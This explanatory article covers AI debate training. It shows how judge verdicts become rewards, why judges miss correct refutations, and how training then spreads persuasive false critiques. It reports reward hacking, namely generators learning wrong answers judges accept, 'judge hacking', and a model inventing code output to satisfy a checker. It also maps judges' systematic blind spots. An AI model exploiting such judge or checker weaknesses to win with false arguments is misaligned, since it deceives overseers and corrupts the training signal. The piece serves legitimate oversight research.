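# Correct refutations that AI debate judges fail to reward

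## How a debate verdict becomes a training signal

AI safety via debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training then makes the winner's behaviour more likely and the loser's less likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they can no longer check themselves. Researchers call this wider problem scalable oversight.

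Much of a debate is refutation, in which one side argues that the other side's claim is false or that its support is unsound. A refutation is correct if its premises are true and they establish its conclusion. A refutation can be correct without the judge noticing, and debate training depends heavily on whether the judge notices.

### Work that people cannot check

Irving and colleagues started from what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to do but still easy to assess. Hardly anyone could control the joints of a simulated robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. A person can neither do nor assess still harder tasks, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find.

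One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws, but the flaws it reports may not be real. Someone therefore has to check each report, and an objection to the report may also be wrong. In a debate, this exchange can continue until it reaches something the judge can settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example, in which an AI agent completes a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then built the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate directly, but an opposing system can go through the same work, find the flawed step, and present that one accusation to the judge.

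The hope is that an argument about the work is easier to judge than the work itself. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate*, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that a good enough judge can follow arguments that he or she could never have come up with. Irving and colleagues also gave the example of the board game Go, where an amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move is any good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

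### The game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The paper's example is about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali won't work because the passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Because the judge may well change sides at every step, the debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

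A debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. Irving and colleagues wanted this because the whole tree would be too big to show to anyone. They also wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent had made several. As a result, the verdict can depend on a single refutation, and if the judge fails to see its force, there may be nothing else in the transcript to correct the verdict.

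### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems and reported the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model supplies the reward instead of a person.

The model in training first plays the generator, "Alice". It receives a problem, reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, with a different prompt, then plays the critic, "Bob". It reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for the critique.

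The judge, a smaller model that stays fixed during training, then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice wins. It is supposed to base this decision on whether her final answer is correct. The researchers sample the decision eight times and average the votes. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward responses become more likely in similar situations and low-reward responses less likely. (A later section gives the formula.) For comparison, the system samples several responses at one turn of the debate, so a batch may hold several critiques of the same solution, each with its own reward. Over many problems, the model comes to produce more of the kinds of responses the judge votes for.

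Copies of one model play both sides, so this is self-play, the method used to train the programs that mastered Go and chess. Irving and colleagues wanted self-play for two reasons. Shared weights keep the debaters evenly matched, whereas a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute. Each side also faces a harder task as the other improves.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, that they use the critic, Bob, only in training. At deployment they keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues his case whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie. They want him to put pressure on Alice by exposing her wrong solutions, so that those solutions earn less reward. When Bob exposes a wrong solution and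 the judge doesn't react, that pressure is missing.

Debate is meant to provide human supervision, but a model acts as the judge, mostly because people are too slow. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In the 2018 proposal, a model that learns to predict human verdicts already stands in for people in most debates.

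The DeepMind researchers knew the right answers to their mathematics problems but used them only to measure the effect of training. The reward came from the judge alone. This restriction makes the experiment informative, because anyone who had the right answers for a real task could train on them directly and skip the debate.

### Assigned answers, or a generator and a critic

Experiments on debate come in two common forms, and refutation has a different place in each.

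In the older form of debate, experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of the model defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as the most tempting. The judge could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's side. Researchers still use this form to test judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true claim and a false one over three rounds, according to El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA*.

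In the other form, which Kenton and colleagues used, the generator chooses the answer it predicts will win, and the critic attacks it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic instead decides whether to agree with the proposed answer and then argues for that position. The DeepMind team tried a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, but his reward was still one minus Alice's, so he would lose by confirming a correct solution.

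The 2018 proposal doesn't exactly match either form. Both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie, which Irving and colleagues considered a strength.

When debaters are assigned answers, one of them always defends a false answer, so the other always has something to refute. When a critic responds to a generator's answer, there is a false answer to refute only if the generator got the problem wrong. At its best, the DeepMind generator was right on about 75% of held-out problems. In roughly three debates out of four, Bob, the critic, therefore had no correct refutation of the final answer to make and could earn a high reward only if the judge rejected a correct answer. The critic trains on a mix of these debates and ones in which it has a real error to report.

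### Why honesty should win

The proposal depends on one claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can only add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime. The rules make Alice split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the upper half, so she has to split again, and she says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second part, and she says one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob points to 14 and 15, and Alice has to name one of them as prime. If she says 15, the judge divides it by three, finds that it isn't prime, and the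 debate ends.

Alice could have put the false count in a different part of the range, but she could not have avoided it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the same is true each time a half with a wrong count is split. Bob only has to follow the error, and the judge never has to count the primes. Each round halves the range in dispute, so this spares the judge far more work when the range is large.

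Now suppose that all debates worked like this, so that every false answer had a refutation the judge would accept and no true answer did. A debater who expects a strong opponent would then lose by lying and could not be beaten while telling the truth. Both debaters can work this out, so both tell the truth. This is what "optimal play" means here: each side makes its best possible moves against an opponent who is doing the same, and neither could do better by switching strategy alone. Honesty is the best strategy in this picture because lies get caught, and the debaters need no prior liking for the truth. (A later section takes up the premises one by one.)

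Irving and colleagues said that whether real debates are like this is an empirical question. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the debaters chose the pixels. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. The natural way to refute "this is an 8" is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the honest debater could not reveal blank pixels.

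### The reward follows the verdict

In that experiment, the honest player had no way to make the refutation. The harder case for training is when a debater makes it correctly, where the judge can see it, and the judge still rules against them.

In an invented example using the DeepMind scoring rule, Alice's solution is wrong because its fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero. Bob writes two critiques. In the first, he names the division and explains why it matters, but the judge doesn't follow, and six of its eight votes go to Alice. That critique earns 0.25, while Alice earns 0.75 for a wrong answer. In the second, Bob calls the solution incomplete and unconvincing but names no error. Only three votes go to Alice, so this critique earns 0.625. The training update then makes vague critiques like the second more likely and correct ones like the first less likely.

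One verdict that fails to reward a correct refutation does little harm among thousands. If the judge errs at random, it will credit the same sort of refutation in other debates, and the errors will partly cancel. They won't cancel if the judge misses that sort of refutation every time.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but decided that this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two debaters who are rewarded together could agree on a consistent set of lies. Training therefore has to use the judge's opinion as a substitute for the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes, as a key assumption, that human input, real or simulated, rewards correct answers reliably enough.

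Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory mostly skipped this part of the problem by assuming that debaters already know how the judge behaves. In their model, debaters see only the verdicts, never the right answers, and must learn from them how the judge decides, so they may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. A mistaken verdict can also cause far more than one error. They construct problems that a learner can master with a fixed number of mistakes, *d*, if every verdict is sound, but where *k* bad verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, *k* bad labels cause roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how often a real judge's errors would multiply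 like this.

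## What a refutation needs in order to be rewarded

A judge can fail to reward a correct refutation in several ways, and one small example from number theory shows most of them. Suppose Alice, the generator, claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The claim looks good at first. Putting in 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, which are all prime, and the formula keeps giving primes up to n = 39. It is still false, and Bob, the critic, has to get the judge to see that. He might write any of these:

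- Refutation A, a counterexample: n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.
- Refutation B, a theorem: no non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients takes only prime values. (Alice's formula is a polynomial, a sum of powers of n multiplied by fixed numbers.)
- Critique C, a bad factorisation: n = 35 gives 1301, which is 7 × 186.

### Correct, checkable and persuasive

The counterexample and the theorem are both correct, but the factorisation is wrong, because 7 × 186 is 1302 and 1301 is prime. The argument from the factorisation correctly concludes that Alice's claim is false, but it doesn't show this, because its premise is false.

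An argument is checkable if the judge can confirm it with the time, knowledge and tools they have. Anyone who can multiply two-digit numbers can confirm the counterexample. A number theorist would accept the theorem at once, but a lay judge who has never seen it can't tell whether it's real or made up.

Bob could address this, because the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a polynomial gives a prime p at some number a. Raising a by any multiple of p changes the value by a multiple of p, so p divides those later values too. If they were all prime, they would all equal p, but only a constant polynomial takes the same value infinitely often. Alice's formula gives 41 at n = 0, so it must also give a multiple of 41 at n = 41. Every term there is a multiple of 41, and the total is 41 × 43. Bob could leave out the theorem and just give the judge n = 41. Arnesen and colleagues say that debaters must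 both discover subtle flaws and explain them.

An argument is persuasive if it is likely to win the verdict, whether or not it is correct. The bad factorisation could persuade a hurried judge because it looks just like the counterexample, with a value of n, a result and two factors. The judge could reject it from the last digits alone, since 7 × 6 is 42 and 1301 doesn't end in 2. A judge who skips this check may well find the factorisation more convincing than the theorem.

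| Bob's argument | Correct? | Can a lay judge confirm it? | Likely to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1681 = 41 × 41 | Yes | Yes, with one multiplication | Yes, if the judge multiplies or trusts Bob |
| B: the theorem on polynomials | Yes | No | Only if the judge takes it on trust |
| C: 1301 = 7 × 186 | No | No, and one multiplication shows that it is false | Yes, if the judge is in a hurry |

Kenton and colleagues found signs of the same gap when they used the correct answers to train Bob while keeping Alice's model fixed. Bob learned reasonably well when he was rewarded for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong. He improved only slowly when he was rewarded for the judge reaching the correct verdict after reading what he wrote. The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves aren't directly comparable. It is also easier to tell that a solution is wrong than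 to find the error, which may explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they suspect that the judge was too noisy to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

### From correct to rewarded

Bob is rewarded for the counterexample only if the judge understands it, confirms or trusts its premises, gives it enough weight, and still accepts it after any reply. The judging rule must also let it decide the verdict. Presentation can also sway the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which rhetorical devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

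A judge can follow an argument without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma is fine. They narrow the dispute to a single inference. It may involve "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms the judge doesn't know, but its form is simple: this object is the left adjoint of that one, that one is unique, left adjoints are unique, so this object is unique. If both debaters accept the premises, the judge can see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't reject one earlier line after another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

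Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also worried that in a debate of 100 statements, a judge who can hold only three in mind at once might be able to check every step but not follow the whole argument.

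Even in the short prime debate, the judge has to accept that 1681 is 41 × 41. The judge could multiply, or could rely on Alice, who has every reason to object if the multiplication is wrong. Irving and colleagues use this idea in a game where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so by leaving it hidden he in effect admits that she told the truth.

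A judge can treat a debater's silence as an admission only if the debater had a chance to reply. In DeepMind's two-turn debates, Alice can't answer the critique, so if it says that 1301 is 7 × 186, the judge has to check this alone. In the three-turn version, she could correctly reply that 7 × 186 is 1302, which might win her the debate even though her claim about primes is false.

A judge's prior beliefs can also keep a correct refutation from being rewarded. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. A judge who has tried ten values of n and found ten primes may suspect that Bob has made a mistake. Irving and colleagues saw a particular risk when Bob's argument needs a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, because the debaters may never defend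 it.

The judge also has to recognize how much a refutation counts against the conclusion. Alice said "every natural number", so one exception disproves her claim. But a judge unused to this kind of reasoning might notice that the formula gives primes for 40 of the 41 values from 0 to 40 and decide that she is basically right. A refutation is harder to weigh when the conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since removing one may not change much. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

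Alice may also win the judge back by replying that 40 is a special case because it is one less than 41. This is partly right, since 40 × 40 + 40 is 40 × 41 and adding 41 makes 41 × 41, but her claim is still false. Irving and colleagues held that if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of a debate, the method isn't working. They proposed measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. In their three-turn debates, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore who spoke last.

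### What the judge has to decide

Even if the judge follows the counterexample, believes it and sticks to it, the reward depends on the question that the judge answers. The same transcript can have different winners depending on whether that question is "Who said the most useful true thing?", "Who is probably right?" or "Is the final answer correct?"

Under the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw. Human debating competitions instead penalise a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered, and Irving and colleagues recognised that people might find their rule unnatural.

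Suppose Alice supports her claim with two points: a list of the 40 primes from n = 0 to n = 39, and a general statement that a polynomial whose coefficients share no common factor can never give a composite number. Bob shows that the general statement is false, because n² + 1 gives 10 at n = 3. By the one-flaw rule he should win. But the list of primes is correct and impressive, and a judge who remembers it may still believe Alice. Irving and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the judge is still swayed by the emotional point after the opponent refutes the weaker one. They thought judges might need explicit instructions about this.

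The judge can reasonably still side with Alice, because people often give bad reasons for true claims, and Bob has so far refuted only her reason, not her claim. So it may seem better to drop the one-flaw rule and ask judges who they honestly believe is right, which is also the simplest instruction.

However, a judge that honestly reports sensible beliefs can still give a correct refutation little or no reward. Early in training, both debaters argue badly. If Bob catches Alice in a mistake, the judge learns little about which of them is right overall, so the verdict may not change. Late in training, Alice usually gives the right answer, and the judge comes to expect this. The judge may then discount a correct objection from Bob, assuming he raised it only because he had to object to something.

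How far a refutation must move the judge to be rewarded depends on the form of the reward. Suppose Bob correctly refutes Alice. If the judge only names a winner, Bob gets no reward for a refutation that doesn't change the winner. If the reward is the judge's probability that Bob is right, a fall in confidence in Alice from 90% to 80% raises his reward from 0.1 to 0.2, and training can reinforce the refutation. Averaging several votes has a similar effect when the votes split. Assigning the answers to the debaters at random also helps late in training, because the judge then has no reason to expect the first speaker to be the honest one.

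Stricter rules also have problems. If every statement stands until someone refutes it, the last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer the final statement. If the first debater to say something false loses, debaters are safest saying very little, so Alice has no reason to offer the intermediate claims that Bob would need to attack.

By the end of 2019, researchers at OpenAI were using a rule that narrows a debate to a single disputed sub-claim. If Alice denies that 1681 is 41 × 41, the debaters argue about that multiplication, and the judge decides the debate on that alone. The judge no longer has to weigh one counterexample against 40 primes. But a debater can lose over a sub-claim that made no difference to the answer.

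### When the step is wrong and the answer is right

The DeepMind rule counts only Alice's final answer. This is clearer than asking who was more useful, but it leaves some correct refutations unrewarded.

Change the example slightly, so that the question is whether n² + n + 41 is always prime. Alice answers no, and gives as her reason that 1301 is 7 × 186. Bob points out that 7 × 186 is 1302 and that 1301 is prime. Everything he says is true, and he has shown that her reason is no good. But her answer is right, so the judge should rule for her, and Bob loses. (If he went on to say that her answer must therefore be wrong, his argument would stop being correct.)

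Bob has made a correct refutation and lost because of the rule, not because the judge made a mistake. If people only need right answers from the trained model, a critic who attacks harmless steps is a nuisance. But if they also mean to rely on its reasoning, the rule is a problem, because it does nothing to stop Alice from reaching right answers by bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of measuring only final answers.

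The rule also makes the judge's work harder. Once Bob shows that a step is unsound, the judge can no longer rely on Alice's derivation but still doesn't know whether her answer is right. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than checking a single error. This removes part of debate's intended advantage.

In one of the printed debates, the judge rewards a correct refutation without finding the right answer itself. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. Alice finds a lower limit for one of the sums and calculates the product at that limit. Bob correctly objects that no positive numbers reach that limit. The judge confirms his point and tries several times to find the true minimum but fails. It still rules for Bob, reasoning that "If a step is incorrect, the entire solution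 derived from it is incorrect."

The verdict was right, because Alice's answer comes to about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97. But the judge reached it by replacing the rule in its instructions with an easier one. A judge who applied that easier rule when Alice said "no, because 1301 is 7 × 186" would rule against a correct answer.

### Telling a missed refutation from other failures

A missed refutation is a correct refutation that a debater stated but that didn't lead the judge to rule for that debater. Several other failures look much the same in the results.

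If Alice's false claim about primes wins, the judge may have overlooked Bob's counterexample. But Bob may also have failed to find one, conceded, as the DeepMind critic often did early in training, or had no room to explain it within the word limit. For some false claims, no debater may be able to locate the flaw. The summary figures don't separate these cases, since Kenton and colleagues count a false positive whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer, whatever the opponent wrote. Someone has to read the critique to see whether it contained a refutation. If it didn't, the remedy is different, because a better judge would still have had no refutation to reward.

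A refutation can also win a debate and still get little of the credit. Suppose Bob gives the counterexample in his first turn, insults Alice in his second, and wins. If both turns receive the same reward, training reinforces the insults along with the counterexample. The amateur watching Go has the same difficulty, since the final score doesn't show which moves were mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues limit this problem by comparing sampled responses one turn at a time. The responses being compared share the same earlier turns, and only their own text contributes to the update. If critiques with the counterexample do better than critiques without it, the turn that contained it gets the credit.

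*MADA-RL* (2026), which trains small models to reason in groups, gives critics credit in another way. The critic reads the answers of several generators and then gives its own. Its training signal includes the term 2 × (R − g), where R measures whether the critic's answer is correct and g is the generators' average accuracy on that question. For a correct answer (R = 1), the term is 1.5 when a quarter of the generators were right and 0.5 when three quarters were, so the critic gets the most credit for being right where the generators failed. But calculating the term requires the right answers, and a debate's reward has to be calculated without them.

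The failure is harder to notice when the bad factorisation leads to the right verdict. If Bob says that 1301 is 7 × 186 and the judge believes him, Alice loses, as she should, because her claim is false. The verdict matches the ground truth (the right answer, which the experimenters know), so a measure of the judge's accuracy counts it as a success. Training on that verdict still makes false factorisations more likely, and Bob can use them just as easily against a true claim. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues note that debate training by definition encourages models to persuade the judge rather than to be honest.

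A correct refutation can also win for the wrong reason. The judge might accept the counterexample only because Bob wrote it confidently and in bold type, in which case a false critique in the same style would be rewarded too. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the solution the same, replacing "1681 = 41 × 41" with the false "1301 = 7 × 186", and seeing whether the verdict changed.

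## How training removes refutations that do not win

Over many training steps, the critic can nearly stop making a kind of argument that keeps losing, even if that argument was correct every time. A small mathematical model shows when this happens.

### The update rule

Suppose that Bob, the critic, faces the same false claim again and again and has a few possible replies. He picks reply i with probability p_i, and it wins a share w_i of the debates in which he uses it. One training step changes the probability as follows:

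new p_i = p_i × exp(η × w_i) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and η (eta) is the step size, which sets how much each step changes Bob's behaviour. Z is the sum of p_j × exp(η × w_j) over all his replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The rule is an idealised version of natural policy gradient, a training method that measures each step by how much it changes the model's behaviour rather than its weights. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that if a model has a separate adjustable score for each possible action, the method reduces to this rule, which theorists already knew as multiplicative weights.

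Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another makes Z cancel:

new p_B / new p_C = (p_B / p_C) × exp(η × (w_B − w_C))

So only the difference between the replies' win rates affects how training changes Bob's behaviour. If a judge more lenient towards Bob made every reply win ten percentage points more often, his behaviour would change in exactly the same way.

A reply's probability rises only if exp(η × w_i) is larger than Z. Because the exponential function curves upwards, Z is never smaller than exp(η × Bob's average win rate). A reply that wins less often than Bob's current average therefore always becomes less likely. When the steps are small, any reply that wins more often than the average becomes more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to natural selection, in which types fitter than the population average spread. Bob's average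 win rate then rises, so a reply that became more likely early in training may become less likely later.

### Twenty steps with two judges

In this example, Bob is arguing against the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, but he hasn't found the counterexample at n = 40. He can cite the theorem about polynomials, which a lay judge can't confirm; offer the false factorisation 1301 = 7 × 186; or concede. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the rule.

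Bob starts by citing the theorem 60% of the time, giving the factorisation 30% of the time and conceding 10% of the time. Before a lay judge, the theorem wins 35% of its debates, the factorisation 55% and a concession 5%. His average win rate is then 38%, so the theorem is below average from the start. With η = 1, his behaviour changes like this:

| Step | Theorem | False factorisation | Concession |
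|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 57.7% | 35.2% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 78.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 96.5% | under 0.1% |

If the judge knows some number theory, Bob might win 65% of the time when he cites the theorem and 45% when he gives the factorisation. After 20 training steps, he would cite the theorem about 99% of the time.

Even at a 65% win rate, the theorem could still lose out to an argument that wins more often. If the factorisation won 85% of debates and a concession 35%, the gaps between win rates would be the same as with the lay judge, and the theorem would again end at 3.5%. But even with the lay judge, if Bob could only cite the theorem or concede, he would end up citing the theorem almost every time, despite losing about two debates in three. Bob drops the theorem because a false argument wins more often, and frequent losses alone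 wouldn't make him drop it.

An argument can also become more common before it declines. If the theorem won 45% of the time before the lay judge, just above Bob's average of 44%, he would use it slightly more often after the first step. But he would also concede less often, which would raise his average above 45%, and from then on he would use the theorem less.

### Noise and bias

The rule also shows why a judge's random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose the judge flips each verdict with probability q, whatever the arguments were. A reply that would have won a share w of its debates now wins

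(1 − q) × w + q × (1 − w) = q + (1 − 2q) × w

If a judge flips a fraction q of its verdicts, the gap between any two replies' win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the same reply stays ahead as long as q is below one half. If the judge who knows number theory flips 20% of verdicts, the theorem wins 59% of the time and the factorisation 47%. The gap is 12 points instead of 20, so the theorem needs about 33 steps to build the lead over the factorisation that it would otherwise build in 20.

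*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general result for a checker that accepts wrong answers at one rate and rejects right answers at another. The difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Rad and colleagues call this factor J. In their analysis, training improves the model when J is positive, and noise then affects how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. Training does nothing on average when J is zero and makes the model worse when J is negative.

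This result holds only if errors are equally likely regardless of the answer's content. A judge with a blind spot, meaning a class of arguments on which it errs systematically, breaks that condition. Compared with the judge who knows number theory, the lay judge rejects the theorem in a further 30% of its debates and accepts the factorisation in a further 10%. These differences turn a 20-point lead for the theorem into a 20-point deficit.

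These systematic errors change about 21% of the verdicts at the start of training. A judge who knew number theory but flipped 30% of verdicts at random would make more mistakes, yet the theorem would still reach about 91% after 20 steps. The number of errors a judge makes is therefore a poor predictor of which arguments will survive.

A general correction for errors also cannot make the theorem hold again. When the two error rates are known, Cai and colleagues subtract the rate of wrong acceptances from each reward and divide by J. Under their assumptions, this recovers the true reward on average. But it subtracts the same amount and divides by the same positive number for every reply, so a reply that won less often before the correction still scores lower after it.

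### Taking more votes

In its debate experiment, DeepMind averaged eight votes from one judge, which makes the reward steadier. A single vote by the lay judge on the theorem is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Averaging eight independent votes reduces this to 0.17, and averaging 800 would reduce it to 0.017. But the expected reward stays at 0.35, so more votes only give Bob a more precise measure of how badly the theorem does with this judge.

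Basing the reward on a majority vote would make the problem worse. With nine independent votes, the theorem's win rate would fall to 17% and the factorisation's would rise to 62%, widening the gap between them from 20 points to 45.

Averaging helps against noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three runs of the same judge was more accurate than a single run is on average. But Kenton and colleagues also trained a generator without a critic, using the same averaged votes, and the generator still learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

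Repeated votes from one model are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled judges repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 paired answers designed to mislead judges. The Qwen3 judges' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between samples. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

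Using different models as judges helps, but less than the number of judges suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

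*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested whether more verdicts would bring judges into line with people. Human votes settled on a preferred system in all 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the human preference in eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed in 16. None of these three studies used debates, but all suggest that models share blind spots that voting won't remove.

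### Training with faulty checkers

The closest training experiments come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can deliberately add errors to the checker and see what the model learns.

Rad and colleagues did this with Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps and tested it on 594 others, with five runs for each setting. They used the learning algorithm GRPO, which sampled eight answers to each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

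| Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model still learned something from a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs, as long as the rejections were random. Accepting wrong programs at the same rate did more harm. The runs were too short to show whether a noisy checker eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

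Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that follow a pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models solved about 20% at first and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models first stopped using the marker, then learned the arithmetic and reached about the same accuracy as with the perfect checker.

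In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. At first this removed nearly all the reward. One model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

The models could give up one correct form of answer without doing worse because they could find another. Bob could do the same if he could replace the theorem with a version of it that the judge can check, such as working out the value at n = 41. If the judge can't recognize any of his correct arguments, his case is closer to another that Egashira and colleagues describe, in which the checker rejects everything from one area of a subject and the model can't improve there. Bob's case is worse because the judge would also reward him for saying something false.

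In one experiment, researchers had the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly kept doing the sums correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy in the "python" case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to go with correct answers. Behaviours that were rare at first and went with wrong answers faded before they could do damage.

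Checkers also reject correct answers unintentionally. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly with unexpected formatting, notation or language. Repairing such errors in training raised the final score modestly, from 51.8 to 54.5. Another study's results are more worrying for debate. Its model-based checker, which worked without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Such errors aren't random, and they are most common on hard problems, where people most need help.

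Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which weakens the evidence. One of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards, so the Qwen results on tolerance of noise may not hold for them.

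### What the opponent learns

When the judge misses a correct refutation, Bob gets too little reward for being right and Alice gets too much for being wrong, because their rewards add up to one. The results showing only mild effects from checkers that reject correct answers therefore apply only to Bob's reward. For Alice, the judge is accepting a wrong answer, an error that did more harm in the programming experiment.

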